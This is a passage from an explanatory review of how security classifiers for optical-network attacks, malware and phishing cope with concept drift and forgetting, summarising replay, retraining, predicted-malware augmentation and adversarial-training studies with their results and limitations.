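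Knapińska and Furdek (2026), in *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection*, studied this on attacks against optical-fibre networks. They used data from a laboratory network under six attacks: light and strong versions of two kinds of jamming and one kind of polarization scrambling, which disturbs the light signal. They used a small neural network to classify measurements as normal or attack, updating it after every batch of 100. Each attack lasted 200 batches, and the sequence repeated after all six.

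A static model recognised only the attack in its training data. The updated model learned all six attacks, but its accuracy dropped again when an old attack returned, no matter how long ago it had last appeared.

If accuracy on a batch falls below 90%, their system replaces some of the normal samples with stored samples from earlier attacks until each class makes up half the batch. A batch of 100 with 15 attack samples would get 35 more.

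With replay, the model recovered its average accuracy 13.5 batches sooner than with ordinary updating. Knapińska and Furdek also compared replay with an existing remedy for forgetting, adding a second hidden layer to the network. Replay took 119 batches to reach the median accuracy and the deeper network took 127. But the deeper network was 13 batches faster at returning to a balanced accuracy of 0.95. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on normal samples and its accuracy on attack samples. The time taken to reach 0.95 is the more useful comparison, because accuracy that simply rises throughout a 200-batch phase passes its own median near batch 100 whether the recovery is fast or slow.

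Using both remedies worked best, and cut the time to reach 0.95 by 37%, or by 57% when the first layer stayed fixed. (The abstract credits the 37% to replay alone, but the results section gives it for the combination.)

The test probably overstates how well replay works. Each attack phase needed about 2,600 attack samples, but the dataset has only 1,440 per attack, so the returning attacks must have reused earlier measurements. In practice, a phisher who brings back an old template will usually have changed something. The method also assumes that labels for each batch are available before the update and that the system can identify which old attack has returned.

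Other researchers retrain on a mix of old and new data. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists this among the existing strategies. *FARM* (2026), a method for sorting malware into families, retrains once it has at least 100 samples of a new family, using those samples together with the original training data. Until then, it uses a quicker adaptation that needs only a few examples.

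Minnei and colleagues point out that if the operator keeps all the data, old samples can come to outnumber new ones. If 500 new pages join 100,000 old ones, they make up about 0.5% of the training data. The operator can give the new pages more weight or discard the oldest pages. It makes sense to discard old legitimate pages first, since new ones are easy to find and attackers may reuse an old phishing template. The stored pages also need protection, because anyone who can alter them can plant a backdoor at the next update.

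### Training before the attack arrives

A filter might need fewer updates if it could learn attacks before they appear. Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, tried this with generative networks that learned how malware families had changed from one period to the next. The researchers applied those changes to current malware and added the results to the training data.

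They tested the idea on the 21 most changeable families in each of two datasets, at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The predicted samples raised the share of malware detected by 1.3 points on the public dataset and 3.2 points on the antivirus company Avast's dataset, compared with a model retrained regularly on real samples. The largest gain in any period was 13 points. Training on real samples from the future, which is impossible in practice, would have added 5.9 and 7 points, so the predictions provided between a fifth and a half of the possible benefit.

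The predictions supplemented weekly or monthly updates and didn't replace retraining. In the Avast data, detectors trained in July and early August caught only 60% to 75% of malware in some October weeks, while those trained on September data caught over 95%. The experiment didn't test whether the predictions would allow longer gaps between updates.

Adversarial training on altered copies of current malware did even less, changing detection by −0.6 points on one dataset and +0.6 on the other. The altered samples made the model harder to fool with similar alterations, but they weren't much like the malware that arrived next.

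The 2026 study by Li, Akil and Bertino also gives little reason to expect fewer updates. They added adversarial training to a malware detector that adapts every month and tested it over five monthly updates. Without adversarial training, an attacker who knew the model and could alter its feature values directly always succeeded. An attacker who altered working program files and saw only the model's scores succeeded 13% of the time. Training against each attack cut these rates to as little as 3.2% and 5.1%, respectively, but training against one attack didn't protect against the other.

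Also training on altered versions of older malware lowered the second rate further, from 5.1% to 3.2%, but it reduced detection of ordinary malware by 32% to 44% and multiplied the training time by 76.8. The defended detector still started from a model that had already adapted to the latest month's data, so even the defenses that needed less computation added to the work of each update.
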